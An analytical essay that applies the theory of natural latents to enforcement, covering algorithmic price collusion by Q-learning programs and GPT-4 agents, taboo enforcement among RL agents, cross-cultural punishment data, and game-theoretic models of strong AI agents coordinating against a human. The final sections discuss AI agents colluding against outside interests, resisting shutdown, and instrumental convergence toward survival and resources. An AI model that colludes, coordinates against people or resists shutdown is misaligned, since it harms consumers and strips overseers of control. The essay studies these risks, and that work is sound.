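*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two competing firms that set prices simultaneously in each period. Each unit costs 1 to make. In a single period, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The firms choose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and their discount factor δ is 0.95.

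Each firm's price comes from a Q-learning program. The program keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted profit from charging price a when s was the pair of prices in the previous period. The table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows, one for each pair of previous prices, and 15 columns. After each period, the program updates only the estimate it has just tested:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

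In the main experiment, α is 0.15, so new evidence gets a weight of 15%. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but sometimes picks a price at random to gather information. The probability of a random choice falls from 100% at the start to about 2% after a million periods. The programs start with no knowledge of the market and can't communicate.

A run ended once both programs' preferred prices in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Across 1,000 runs, the programs gained on average 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with the single-period equilibrium. The gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35 and was also small for programs that couldn't remember past prices.

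Calvano and colleagues then forced one program, for one period, to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. In the next period, the other program cut its own price, to about 1.54 on average for pairs that had settled on 1.78, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

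Ordinary prices could not have revealed this response, because two programs that both charge 1.78 in every period use only one of the 225 rows in their tables. A forced price cut moves them to a different row. The experimenters decide when to make the cut, so a change in demand can't explain what follows, though it might have in the railway data.

### What differs from run to run

Only 28% of the runs ended with both programs charging the same constant price. In 37%, each program charged a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the rest the prices moved in a cycle. When the programs charged the same constant price, that price took ten different values across runs, from 1.62 to 1.97. The entropy of this shared price, calculated from the published frequencies, is about 3.0 bits.

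For an observer who knows how the programs were trained and that both programs in a pair charge the same constant price, that price is an exact natural latent of 3.0 bits over their ordinary prices. The prices of two programs from separate runs share 0 bits, as halves of separate runs did in the naming game. The article doesn't give the joint table of prices needed to do the calculation for runs with unequal prices.

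Calvano and colleagues found that the responses to a price cut also varied, with their strength depending "rather capriciously" on how far prices had moved. Averaging the tables of programs that had settled on the same price produced no recognisable pattern apart from a spike at that price. When trained programs were given new partners from other runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way as the programs kept learning.

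This kind of rematching can test mediation. If the long-run price mediated between two paired programs' complete tables, swapping partners among pairs with the same price would make no difference on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tried such swaps on 1,024 newly trained pairs, with learning switched off. On a price index where 0 is the single-period equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.669, but new pairs formed by swapping partners between original pairs with matching prices averaged only 0.138.

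These averages set a minimum for the mediation error. The available prices run from −0.1 to 1.1 on the index, so if we rescale it to run from 0 to 1, the averages become 0.641 and 0.198. Two distributions with these averages differ by at least as much as two coins with these probabilities of heads. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coins is

0.641 log₂(0.641/0.198) + 0.359 log₂(0.359/0.802) ≈ 0.67 bits

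The long-run price therefore leaves unexplained at least 0.67 bits of the information the tables share, assuming each price was as common among the swapped pairs as among the original ones.

The full history of prices during training would mediate exactly in Calvano and colleagues' baseline model, because it determines every update to both tables. But the history is hundreds of thousands of periods long, and no one could recover it from a finished table. A coarser feature that the two tables share might be a better candidate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their trained tables, so others can test such features, although 1,024 pairs are far too few to estimate everything that two complete tables share.

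One can look for such features by drawing a pair's strategies as a graph, with a dot for each pair of prices and an arrow to the prices that the programs would charge next. In 92% of Calvano and colleagues' runs, every dot eventually led to the long-run prices. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) studies a setting in which all the Nash equilibria are known. Three features of the graphs, including the average path length, correlate with how collusive an equilibrium is, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. Collusive strategies thus seem to form a loose class. But the arrows depend on both programs' tables, so neither program alone determines the graph's shape. Such features are therefore more promising as latents over whole pairs than over the two programs in a pair.

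*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) finds that restricting what pricing programs observe during training can make their collusion robust in new settings. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, each program in the experiment saw only its own previous price. Such a program can't respond to a rival's price cut, so high prices carry over to new partners without any punishment.

### Whether the response is a punishment

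Economists call high prices *genuine* collusion if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that the collusion is *spurious* if the programs have merely failed to find profitable price cuts.

A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so once it rarely chooses prices at random, it may never correct a low estimate of what a price cut would earn. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a related process, spontaneous coupling, in which the two programs' estimates become statistically linked and the programs periodically coordinate on profitable prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that firms running independent pricing experiments with standard learning methods can often reach seemingly collusive prices.

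Calvano and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their programs priced almost competitively when they were impatient or had no memory, as one would expect if high prices depended on punishment. In about half of the runs, neither program could do better against the other at the prices they reached. After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues thought this would be unlikely in a system that was merely returning to its resting point.

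Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to a forced cut but reached a different conclusion about it.

| Finding | Pairs out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| The rival's price fell after a forced cut | 1,013 |
| The rival's price fell after a forced rise | 960 |
| A one-period cut reduced the cutter's discounted profit | 946 |
| Every starting point led to the same long-run price or cycle | 914 |
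| Both programs were playing an exact best response | 1 |

The return to high prices is weak evidence of a punishment scheme because most pairs had no other prices to settle at. Even pairs with random tables returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs. If an observer thinks a pair is equally likely to be trained or random, learning whether it returns after one forced change reduces the uncertainty about which it is from 1 bit to 0.857 bits. The speed of the return is a better clue, since trained pairs took about 5 periods and random ones about 14.

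The depth of the response is harder to dismiss, because a random table would on average send the price to 1.70, the middle of the range, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs cut their price from 1.78 to about 1.54. The similar response to a forced price rise doesn't rule out punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that an enforcement scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed path, even a generous one.

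For their strongest evidence, they held one program's table fixed and calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against it. On average, switching to that sequence raised the other program's discounted profit by 17.5%. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy was unprofitable, but a longer plan that accounted for the rival's responses was usually profitable. So the rival's responses make a single price cut unprofitable, but they don't make the high prices an equilibrium.

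This result seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their runs were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test looked only for one-step improvements at the prices normally reached. They also trained most of their own programs for a fixed 2 million periods instead of using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. When they did use that rule, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, but they trained only five pairs this way. A larger set would show how many pairs come close to equilibrium.

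The dispute continues. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which appeared a month before the critique, treats the trained programs as following a simple penal code, with one path for cooperation and a punishment path for each player who departs from it. This reading is based on Calvano and colleagues' results, so the same objections apply to it.

The programs don't have a general rule for responding to cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 programs with an opponent that used grim trigger. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut the opponent and set off permanent punishment. The programs' tables could hold a proper punishment rule, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in the same format.

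### Language models that plan to avoid price wars

Language-model agents can reach high prices without a long period of training together. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market, with quantities multiplied by 100. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. In each period, an agent saw prices from up to 100 past periods and its own notes, then wrote new notes and chose a price.

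Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated the goal of long-run profit, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the single-period equilibrium with both sets, but higher with the profit-focused instructions, which led to profits close to a monopolist's. The paper's latest version, from August 2026, adds a test of GPT-5.2 with the profit-focused instructions. Its average price was 1.79 and its median 1.72, so high prices persisted in a much newer model.

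Prices also stayed high when the two agents had different instructions. Unlike the Q-learning programs, these agents had no history with a particular partner. But both ran on the same model, so the result doesn't show that prices would stay high between agents running on different models.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and an automated measure rated 221 of these closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To find out whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The deletion was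 the same in both cases, so it can't explain the opposite effects.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes similar reasoning in another market. In a representative run, two patient agents settled on prices within a cent of each other, and they often mentioned stability and avoiding price wars in their written reasoning.

The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated that an agent given the profit-focused instructions lowers its price by about 0.01 after its competitor cuts by 0.10. About half of any change carries over to the next period, so the total response over several periods is about 0.02.

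An average response of this size would not make a price cut unprofitable. If both firms charge 1.80, each earns 32.7 per period. A firm that charges 1.70 for one period earns 35.5, a gain of 2.8. If it then returns to 1.80, the rival's response costs it only about 1.1 in total, even without discounting. The agents may respond more strongly to a large and obvious cut, but they may also overestimate the risk of a price war.

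Testing the enforcement scheme as a latent would require recording how each agent responds to the same forced price cuts in many separate runs. The published results include ordinary prices and the effects of changing an agent's plans, but no responses to forced cuts. Fish and colleagues' simulations can be restarted from any period, so this experiment would be easy to run.

The notes reveal little about which instructions an agent received. If an observer initially thinks the two sets of instructions are equally likely, reading a sentence that mentions a price war reduces the uncertainty only from 1 bit to about 0.97 bits. The instructions also don't mediate between the two agents' prices, because each agent's price depends in part on what its competitor has just charged.

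### Learning to enforce a pointless rule

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) built punishment into the environment and studied how agents learn to use it, whereas the pricing programs had to develop any punishment themselves. The paper was published in *PNAS* in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

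Each population had twelve agents, eight of which played at a time. They moved around a grid and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One of the 24 colours of berry was poisonous. Eating it reduced the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after 100 steps, so an agent could hardly learn from experience which berry had harmed it. Agents could also zap one another with a beam, which normally took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

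Köster and colleagues compared three versions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change colour. An agent earned a net 15 points for zapping a marked agent. The third version added a pointless taboo on a harmless berry, with the same mark and the same reward for punishing.

Agents in all three versions quickly learned not to zap unmarked agents. In the versions with taboos, they then became better at zapping marked agents, and finally learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with both the useful and the pointless taboo spent less time poisoned than agents with only the useful one. Their total reward as a group was also higher, but only in the middle of training, because following and enforcing a pointless rule reduces reward.

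Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. More taboos lead to more violations early in training, which give agents more chances to learn how to find and zap a marked agent. That skill works for any taboo, whereas avoiding a forbidden berry requires learning its colour. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.50, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

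Suppose the experimenters had picked the pointless taboo at random from the 23 harmless colours, separately for each population. If every agent learned to avoid exactly the forbidden berries, each agent's eating habits would reveal the choice, which carries log₂ 23 ≈ 4.5 bits. The choice would be an exact natural latent over those habits. But a marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate, so agents would treat marked agents the same way in every population, and that treatment would reveal none of the 4.5 bits.

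The method of enforcement is the same across populations because the environment supplies the mark and rewards punishment. Köster and colleagues showed that separately trained populations can learn the same general form of enforcement under these conditions, but not that agents would invent it. An observer who knows the reward for zapping could predict the punishment without watching the agents, so the scheme would carry almost no information.

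A test on the real populations would need measurements of at least two agents from each. Köster and colleagues collected suitable measurements by placing single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent and timing how long each agent took to approach or zap it. The published charts show averages and one point per population, so readers can't tell from them how closely agents in the same population resemble each other.

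*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) had earlier proposed that pointless rules are also useful because they make a system of norms easier to read. Agents in its model have to judge whether enough of the group is willing to punish violations. Breaking a pointless rule does little direct harm, so the group can tolerate frequent violations, and newcomers can see from the reactions who is willing to punish. But those reactions are good evidence about the important rules only if the group enforces both kinds of rule in the same way, as the shared mark and beam ensured in Köster and colleagues' experiment.

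## Norms and sanctions across human societies

Human societies, unlike Köster and colleagues' agents, had to invent their own sanctions, and often did so far apart from one another. If each observable is a whole society, described by its customs, a latent has to be something we can infer from any one society about the rest. The candidates are people's approval of cooperation, their punishment of violations, how they punish, and whom the punishment protects.

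### Approval of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to pick out seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The theory predicts that people everywhere consider all seven good.

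Their evidence came from a digital archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies from six regions of the world. Of these, 761 expressed a moral view of at least one of the seven behaviours, giving 962 observations, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific people among whom stealing openly could win admiration as a show of dominance, although seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk supported respect for property.

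All but one of 962 observations show approval of cooperation, so the moral view in a randomly chosen observation has only 0.012 bits of entropy. An observer who already knows this can treat approval as practically constant. Because it appears in any society, it can't explain why two societies differ.

The same fact would be informative to an observer who had never met human beings. Suppose this observer assigns probability 1/2 to every society approving of all seven behaviours, and 1/2 to each society approving or disapproving of each one at random. Which of these is true is then a 1-bit latent that mediates exactly between societies. A record of four behaviours from one society leaves an average of 0.17 bits of uncertainty about the latent, and a record of all seven leaves 0.03. (Curry and colleagues found evidence of 4.4 behaviours per society on average.) A universal can therefore be a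 very good natural latent, but only for an observer who doesn't yet know that it is universal.

There is some reason to doubt the coding. Coders could count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval, even though the phrase might be the ethnographer's rather than the society's. Two authors first read every paragraph, and a third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, saw only the 1,426 paragraphs they had selected. Agreement between the two sets of codes was 0.58 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, partly because the third coder included sharing in general. But the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was favourable or unfavourable, so better agreement would probably not have changed the main result.

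Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed resources in only 9. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values (correlation 0.43), so many of the gaps are probably values that ethnographers didn't write down.

In comments published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise things that seem unrelated to cooperation, such as the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that people favour whichever version of a cooperative norm benefits them. In one experiment they cite, a player who had done three times as much work as another thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other player preferred an equal split.

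Neither objection casts much doubt on the finding that people everywhere approve of cooperation, but both suggest that the details are more useful than the general finding. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others put group before family, but they couldn't measure this because they recorded only whether a value was present.

### Willingness to punish

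*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and American students. In one game, the first player divides a day's wage with a second player. A third player, who has half a day's wage, can punish the first player by giving up a fifth of it to reduce the first player's money by three times that amount. The game is anonymous and played only once, so a purely selfish third player would never punish.

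In every population, punishment became rarer as the offer rose from nothing to an equal split, but populations differed greatly in how much they punished. When the first player offered nothing, about 28% of third players among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania punished them, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In a second game, the recipient could reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Overall, 56.5% of recipients rejected an offer of a tenth of the money, but in five societies fewer than 15% did.

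Later studies of children found a similar mixture. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment in six societies that found similarities in how third-party punishment develops between the ages of 4 and 14. MindBlog's *Children universally across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022) summarises a study by Kanngiesser and colleagues in which children corrected peers who broke a sorting rule, but their styles of protest differed between societies.

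Anonymous games may be a poor guide to ordinary life. The British Psychological Society reported comments by the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who pointed out that people in small ancestral groups all knew one another and would rarely if ever have punished anonymously.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) studied repeated interactions and found a difference that matters more for cooperation. In the same experiment run in 16 cities, 1,120 students played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and could contribute some to a common project, which paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens per token contributed. Each token contributed therefore cost the contributor 0.6 tokens but benefited the group. After each round, players could pay one token to take three from another player.

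Students in all 16 cities punished people who contributed less than they did, and the differences between cities were only weakly significant. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and think revenge is one cause, since players who had just lost tokens to punishment did more of it. Where antisocial punishment was more common, punishing low contributors raised their contributions less (rank correlation −0.87). With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities.

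People in all 16 groups were willing to pay to punish others, so this willingness is of little use in predicting whether a group cooperates. Whom they punish is far more informative. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak civic norms. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the study measured civic norms partly by asking whether tax evasion and fare-dodging are ever justified. The study covered only 16 groups, all students, so its results are suggestive at best about whole countries.

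### Kinds of sanction, and whom they protect

*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) looked for four kinds of sanction in ethnographies of 131 mostly non-industrial societies. It found physical punishment in 38%, material penalties such as fines in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%. Reputational sanctions were more common in egalitarian societies and in those that didn't store food, while material sanctions were more common in those that stored it.

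These percentages are probably too low. Garfield and colleagues read one ethnography per society and counted a sanction as absent if the ethnography did not mention it. They found only one explicit statement that people did not use a particular sanction, and longer ethnographies contained more evidence of all four kinds of sanction. Visitors are especially likely to miss gossip.

Even with perfect records, the kind of sanction would be a poor latent over societies, because learning that one society uses fines tells us little about a distant one. A complete list of which societies use fines would satisfy the mediation condition exactly, but it would fail the redundancy condition, because observing one society gives only that society's entry. If 35% of societies use fines, independently of one another, each missing entry leaves 0.934 bits of uncertainty, or about 121 bits for the other 130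 societies. Under that independence, the societies share no information about fines, so a constant would also satisfy the mediation condition.

Societies also differ in whom punishment protects. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded 3,961 passages about 60 societies. They estimate that third parties punish offenders in 94% of the societies and that victims themselves retaliate in 67%. Among societies with third-party punishment, people punish on behalf of the wider community in 93%, kin in 39%, and friends or allies in 9%. Punishment on behalf of kin was more common where kinship organises more of social life, and punishment on behalf of the community was more common in societies with specialised work and political institutions.

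The study's search for passages used subject headings such as "police" and "sanctions", which may have favoured organised punishment over private revenge. But the study is good evidence that states are not alone in punishing on behalf of the community. In a preliminary count, 27% of the passages describing such punishment clearly involved no formal institution.

### Shared ancestry and contact

Two societies may use the same sanction because both inherited it or because one copied it from the other. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and it affects natural latents because the resulting correlation is real even if the payoffs did not cause it.

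Suppose an ancestral society punished theft with either fines or beatings, with equal odds. It split into two societies, and each independently switched to the other sanction with probability 0.1. Both sanctions deter theft equally well. The two societies' sanctions then share 0.320 bits of information, the same as for two drivers who each take the wrong side of the road 10% of the time. The ancestral sanction satisfies the mediation condition exactly, but it satisfies the redundancy condition only approximately, because knowing either society's current sanction leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the ancestral one. Neither the set of possible equilibria nor the fact that theft is punished explains any of the correlation.

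*Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (2024) distinguishes two broad explanations for why punishment differs between societies. One is that the same human psychology responds to different conditions, and the other is cultural evolution. Under the first explanation, societies' punishment practices would be independent of one another once an observer knew the conditions. If cultural evolution is responsible, the observer would also need to know the societies' history for this independence to hold.

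Garfield and colleagues' analysis of the 131 societies favours the first explanation. They used a family tree of human populations to estimate how much of the variation in each sanction follows lines of descent. The central estimates were 4% for reputational sanctions, 6% for execution, 14% for physical punishment and 17% for material penalties. They conclude that punishment adapts quickly to local conditions. But the estimates are uncertain, and the range for material penalties reaches 41%. Counting a sanction as absent when the records don't mention it also adds noise that would hide some inheritance, and a family tree doesn't capture customs that unrelated neighbours borrowed from each other.

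In experiments by Henrich and colleagues, populations that punished more also gave more to strangers when there was no threat of punishment. Their check for shared history was cruder: they compared populations only within continents. The estimated slope of the relationship rose from 0.23 to 0.31, so continental history doesn't seem to explain it, but contact between neighbouring peoples still might.

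### How strictly a society punishes

Strictness varies by degree, so we can represent it as a real number, M. In Henrich and colleagues' game with a third player, we can measure each person's strictness by the lowest offer they would not punish. They found that 38.2% of the variation in this measure was between populations and the rest was within them.

Suppose strictness follows a bell curve both between and within populations, and that two researchers each question n people from the same society. Once M is known, the two samples are independent, so M mediates exactly. Calculating how much one sample reveals:

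| People in each sample | Remaining uncertainty about M, as a share of the spread between societies | Bits the two samples share | Bits about M that the second sample would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 13% | 2.49 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4.14 | 0.50 |

The last column is the stochastic redundancy error. It rises towards half a bit as the samples grow, even though the estimate of M becomes very precise. This is possible because bits measure the ratio between the uncertainty before and after new evidence. With 1,000 people, the second sample narrows the remaining uncertainty from 4.0% of the original spread to 2.8%. That is a tiny improvement in absolute terms, but it halves the variance, which is worth half a bit here as it was for the coin with its bias printed on a label. (In the deterministic form the error has no limit, because no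 sample fixes every decimal place of M.)

Choosing a different latent wouldn't help. A 2026 series of posts that begins with *Introduction* works out the theory of natural latents for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. If the two sample averages have correlation ρ, the simplest exact mediator carries ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) bits, and the samples share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. By the sum rule, the total redundancy error of any exact mediator is at least the difference between these, log₂(1 + ρ). This approaches 1 bit as ρ approaches 1, or half a bit for each sample. The error falls to zero only at exactly ρ = 1, when the two averages are always identical.

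A latent that explains all the correlation has a redundancy error of half a bit. The series also shows that this error falls quickly if a little of the correlation can be left unexplained. With 100 people in each sample, the best latent that leaves 0.13 of the 2.49 shared bits unexplained has a redundancy error of 0.25 bits per sample. A much coarser latent records only whether the society is stricter than average. Even in the deterministic form, a sample leaves about 0.13 bits of this latent undetermined, but the latent can explain at most 1 of the 2.49 bits.

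### Villages and markets

A village might shame someone who cheats a neighbour, while a market authority might fine a trader for using false weights. We can use *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* to decide whether these are instances of one concept. The paper began with a similar question about what makes a marker's redness the same as a car's.

Consider an observer who doesn't know whether some data come from a village or a market, and gives the village probability w. The observer's predictions are then a mixture:

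P(X) = w × P_village(X) + (1 − w) × P_market(X)

The rule for working out the latent from the observables must be the same in both settings. Requiring the latent to be natural to within a small error for every w between 0 and 1 is demanding, and it trivially implies that the latent is natural to within the same error in the village alone (w = 1) and in the market alone (w = 0).

Suppose each place is either strict or lenient, and each resident's experience reveals which. If the observables also record the kind of sanction, strictness is an exact natural latent in either setting alone but not in the mixture. At w = 0.5 it leaves 1 bit unexplained, because if one resident mentions a fine, we know the other also lives under fines. If the observables record only how severe the sanction is for the offender, strictness is exact at every w. Whether shaming and fines count as one concept or two therefore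 depends on how much detail the observables record.

If redundancy holds in the mixture, it also holds in each setting, and there is no need to test other weights. Learning whether the data come from a village or a market can't, on average, increase uncertainty about the latent, so the mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of the errors in the two settings. This gives the same bound as for Alice and Bob's models, so the guarantee is again weak for a setting with little weight.

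Mediation must be tested across a wide range of weights on the settings being mixed. Suppose two bystanders in a village either both join in a punishment or both stay out, while in a market exactly one of them joins, with equal odds in each case. In an equal mixture of the two settings, one bystander's action reveals nothing about the other's, so strictness mediates exactly. If w is the village's weight, strictness leaves 0.029 bits of mutual information between their actions unexplained at w = 0.6, 0.531 bits at w = 0.9, and a full bit in either setting alone.

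For mediation, the bystanders are also a counterexample to the version of the theorem used for Alice and Bob, which considers only small changes in the weights. At w = 0.5 the error is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in w barely changes it, yet the latent fails badly in both settings.

Sanctions may also serve different purposes in real villages and markets. Fitouchi and Singh propose that fines and corporal punishment in small-scale societies serve mainly to restore cooperation between an offender and a victim, not to enforce group norms. If they are right, a villager who pays compensation may soon be dealing with the victim again, while a trader who pays a fine to the authorities still has an unresolved dispute with the customer. A study that recorded only the cost to the offender would treat the two payments as the same. A study that also recorded who received the money and whether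 the two parties dealt with each other afterwards would probably find two concepts.

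## Powerful agents and humans: what a shared concept of enforcement leaves open

We can know that a society punishes offenders without knowing whom it protects. This would matter a great deal if powerful AI systems came to rely on punishing one another. If they all learned that conditional punishment sustains cooperation, they would share that concept with people and could accurately describe a human feud or a cartel's price war. But they might still have no reason to treat people well.

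### Understanding punishment and being moved by it

Two agents with opposite aims can have the same natural latent, because the mediation and redundancy conditions don't depend on what either agent wants. An agent that understands punishment could use the concept to follow the rules, to work out when a violation would go unnoticed, or to find people whom nobody would defend.

Punishment changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that can carry out long plans and whose goals partly conflict with their owners' goals. Under current law such a system is property, and its owner may shut it down or reprogram it at will. The system already expects its owner to turn it off, so further legal penalties would hardly deter it, however well it understood them.

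An agent might also follow a norm because it values the norm itself, without any threat. But that would depend on the agent's goals, and we couldn't infer it from the agent's understanding of the concept of enforcement.

### Two strong agents and a human

Suppose two strong agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). In every round, each agent also names a whole number from 0 to 10, and a human, who for now has no moves, gets the larger number as a payoff. The numbers don't affect the agents' own payoffs. Either agent alone can guarantee the human a high payoff, but the human gets 0 only if both agents name 0.

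For any number h, suppose both agents cooperate and name h until one of them does anything else, after which both defect and name 0 forever. An agent that names a different number gains nothing and triggers the punishment. As before, defecting doesn't benefit an agent overall if δ is at least 1/2. All eleven values of h are therefore possible in equilibrium, including the one in which the agents punish each other for any kindness to the human.

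If an observer thinks the eleven conventions equally likely, h has log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits of entropy. Each agent's conduct reveals h and is otherwise fixed, so h is an exact natural latent over the two agents. "Punishes defection" was an exact natural latent over written strategies in an earlier example. Here it is constant because all eleven conventions include the same punishment, so it explains none of the 3.46 bits.

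If the human can instead leave and live alone on a payoff of 5, the two agents can no longer hold the human below 5, so 5 is the human's minmax payoff. Every equilibrium gives each player at least their minmax payoff on average, because a player who expected less could do better by responding as well as possible in every round. Only the conventions from 5 to 10 remain possible, which leaves log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits open.

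| Human's minmax payoff | Conventions that remain | Bits left open | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.58 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.58 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The averages assume equal odds, which nothing in the folk theorem supports. A low entropy also does not mean that the human does well. If the only possible payoffs were 0 and 1, the convention would have just 1 bit of entropy, and the human would average 0.5.

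An observer may also not know how much humans can secure. Suppose this floor is either 0 or 5, with equal odds, and is the same everywhere, while many separate pairs of agents each settle on their own convention. The floor then mediates exactly between pairs, as the discount factor did between fishing villages. Seeing how one pair treats a human leaves 0.724 bits of uncertainty about the floor, because a payoff of 7 might reflect human leverage or luck. Seeing ten pairs leaves 0.012 bits. Someone who has watched one group of AI systems treat people well therefore has only weak evidence that people could secure such treatment elsewhere.

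### Where a floor comes from

The human's floor depends partly on how well the strong agents can coordinate. Suppose the human hides in one of two places and gets 10, unless both agents search that place, in which case the human gets 0. If the agents choose independently, they do best by searching each place half the time, which catches the human one time in four and leaves the human with an average of 7.5. If they secretly toss one coin and both search the place it picks, they catch the human half the time, and the floor drops to 5. Coordination of this general kind has already happened. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents had coordinated with one another against an outside company's interests.

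Being able to hurt the strong agents protects the human less than being able to leave. A threat of retaliation doesn't raise the human's minmax payoff, because that payoff doesn't depend on what the others would lose by forcing it on the human. Retaliation can still rule out some equilibria by making the strong agents lose too much in them.

Return to the human who can't leave, and add a device that costs each agent L in every round in which the human gets less than 5. If both agents cooperate and name 0, each gets 3 − L. An agent that defects and names 5 avoids the loss and gets 5 once, then 1 in every later round. The harsh convention is therefore an equilibrium if

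(3 − L)/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (2 + L)/4. At L = 1, agents with a δ of 0.75 or more can keep treating the human harshly, because each would punish the other for giving in. If L is above 2, they can't hold the human below 5 in every round. At least one agent would then average less than 1, which either agent can get by defecting and naming 5. To protect the human, the threat has to cost the agents more than they gain from cooperating with each other.

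### Convergence on means

In a better-known argument, Stephen Omohundro (*The Basic AI Drives*, 2008) and Nick Bostrom (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012) tried to predict how AI systems would behave without assuming that they cooperate. They argued that agents with very different final goals, meaning things they want for their own sake, would pursue many of the same means. Whether an agent wants to fetch coffee or make paperclips, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals and has plenty of resources. This tendency to pursue the same means is called *instrumental convergence*.

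Bostrom combined it with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If that is right, we can't infer from an AI system's intelligence that it cares about people. A highly capable system with some unrelated goal might take resources that people need, or disable people who could switch it off.

Later work tried to formalise this. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, for instance, concerns agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops that assumption. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. He imagines an agent whose ranking of outcomes comes from a random process that favours no outcome, excludes no ranking and practically never produces complete indifference.

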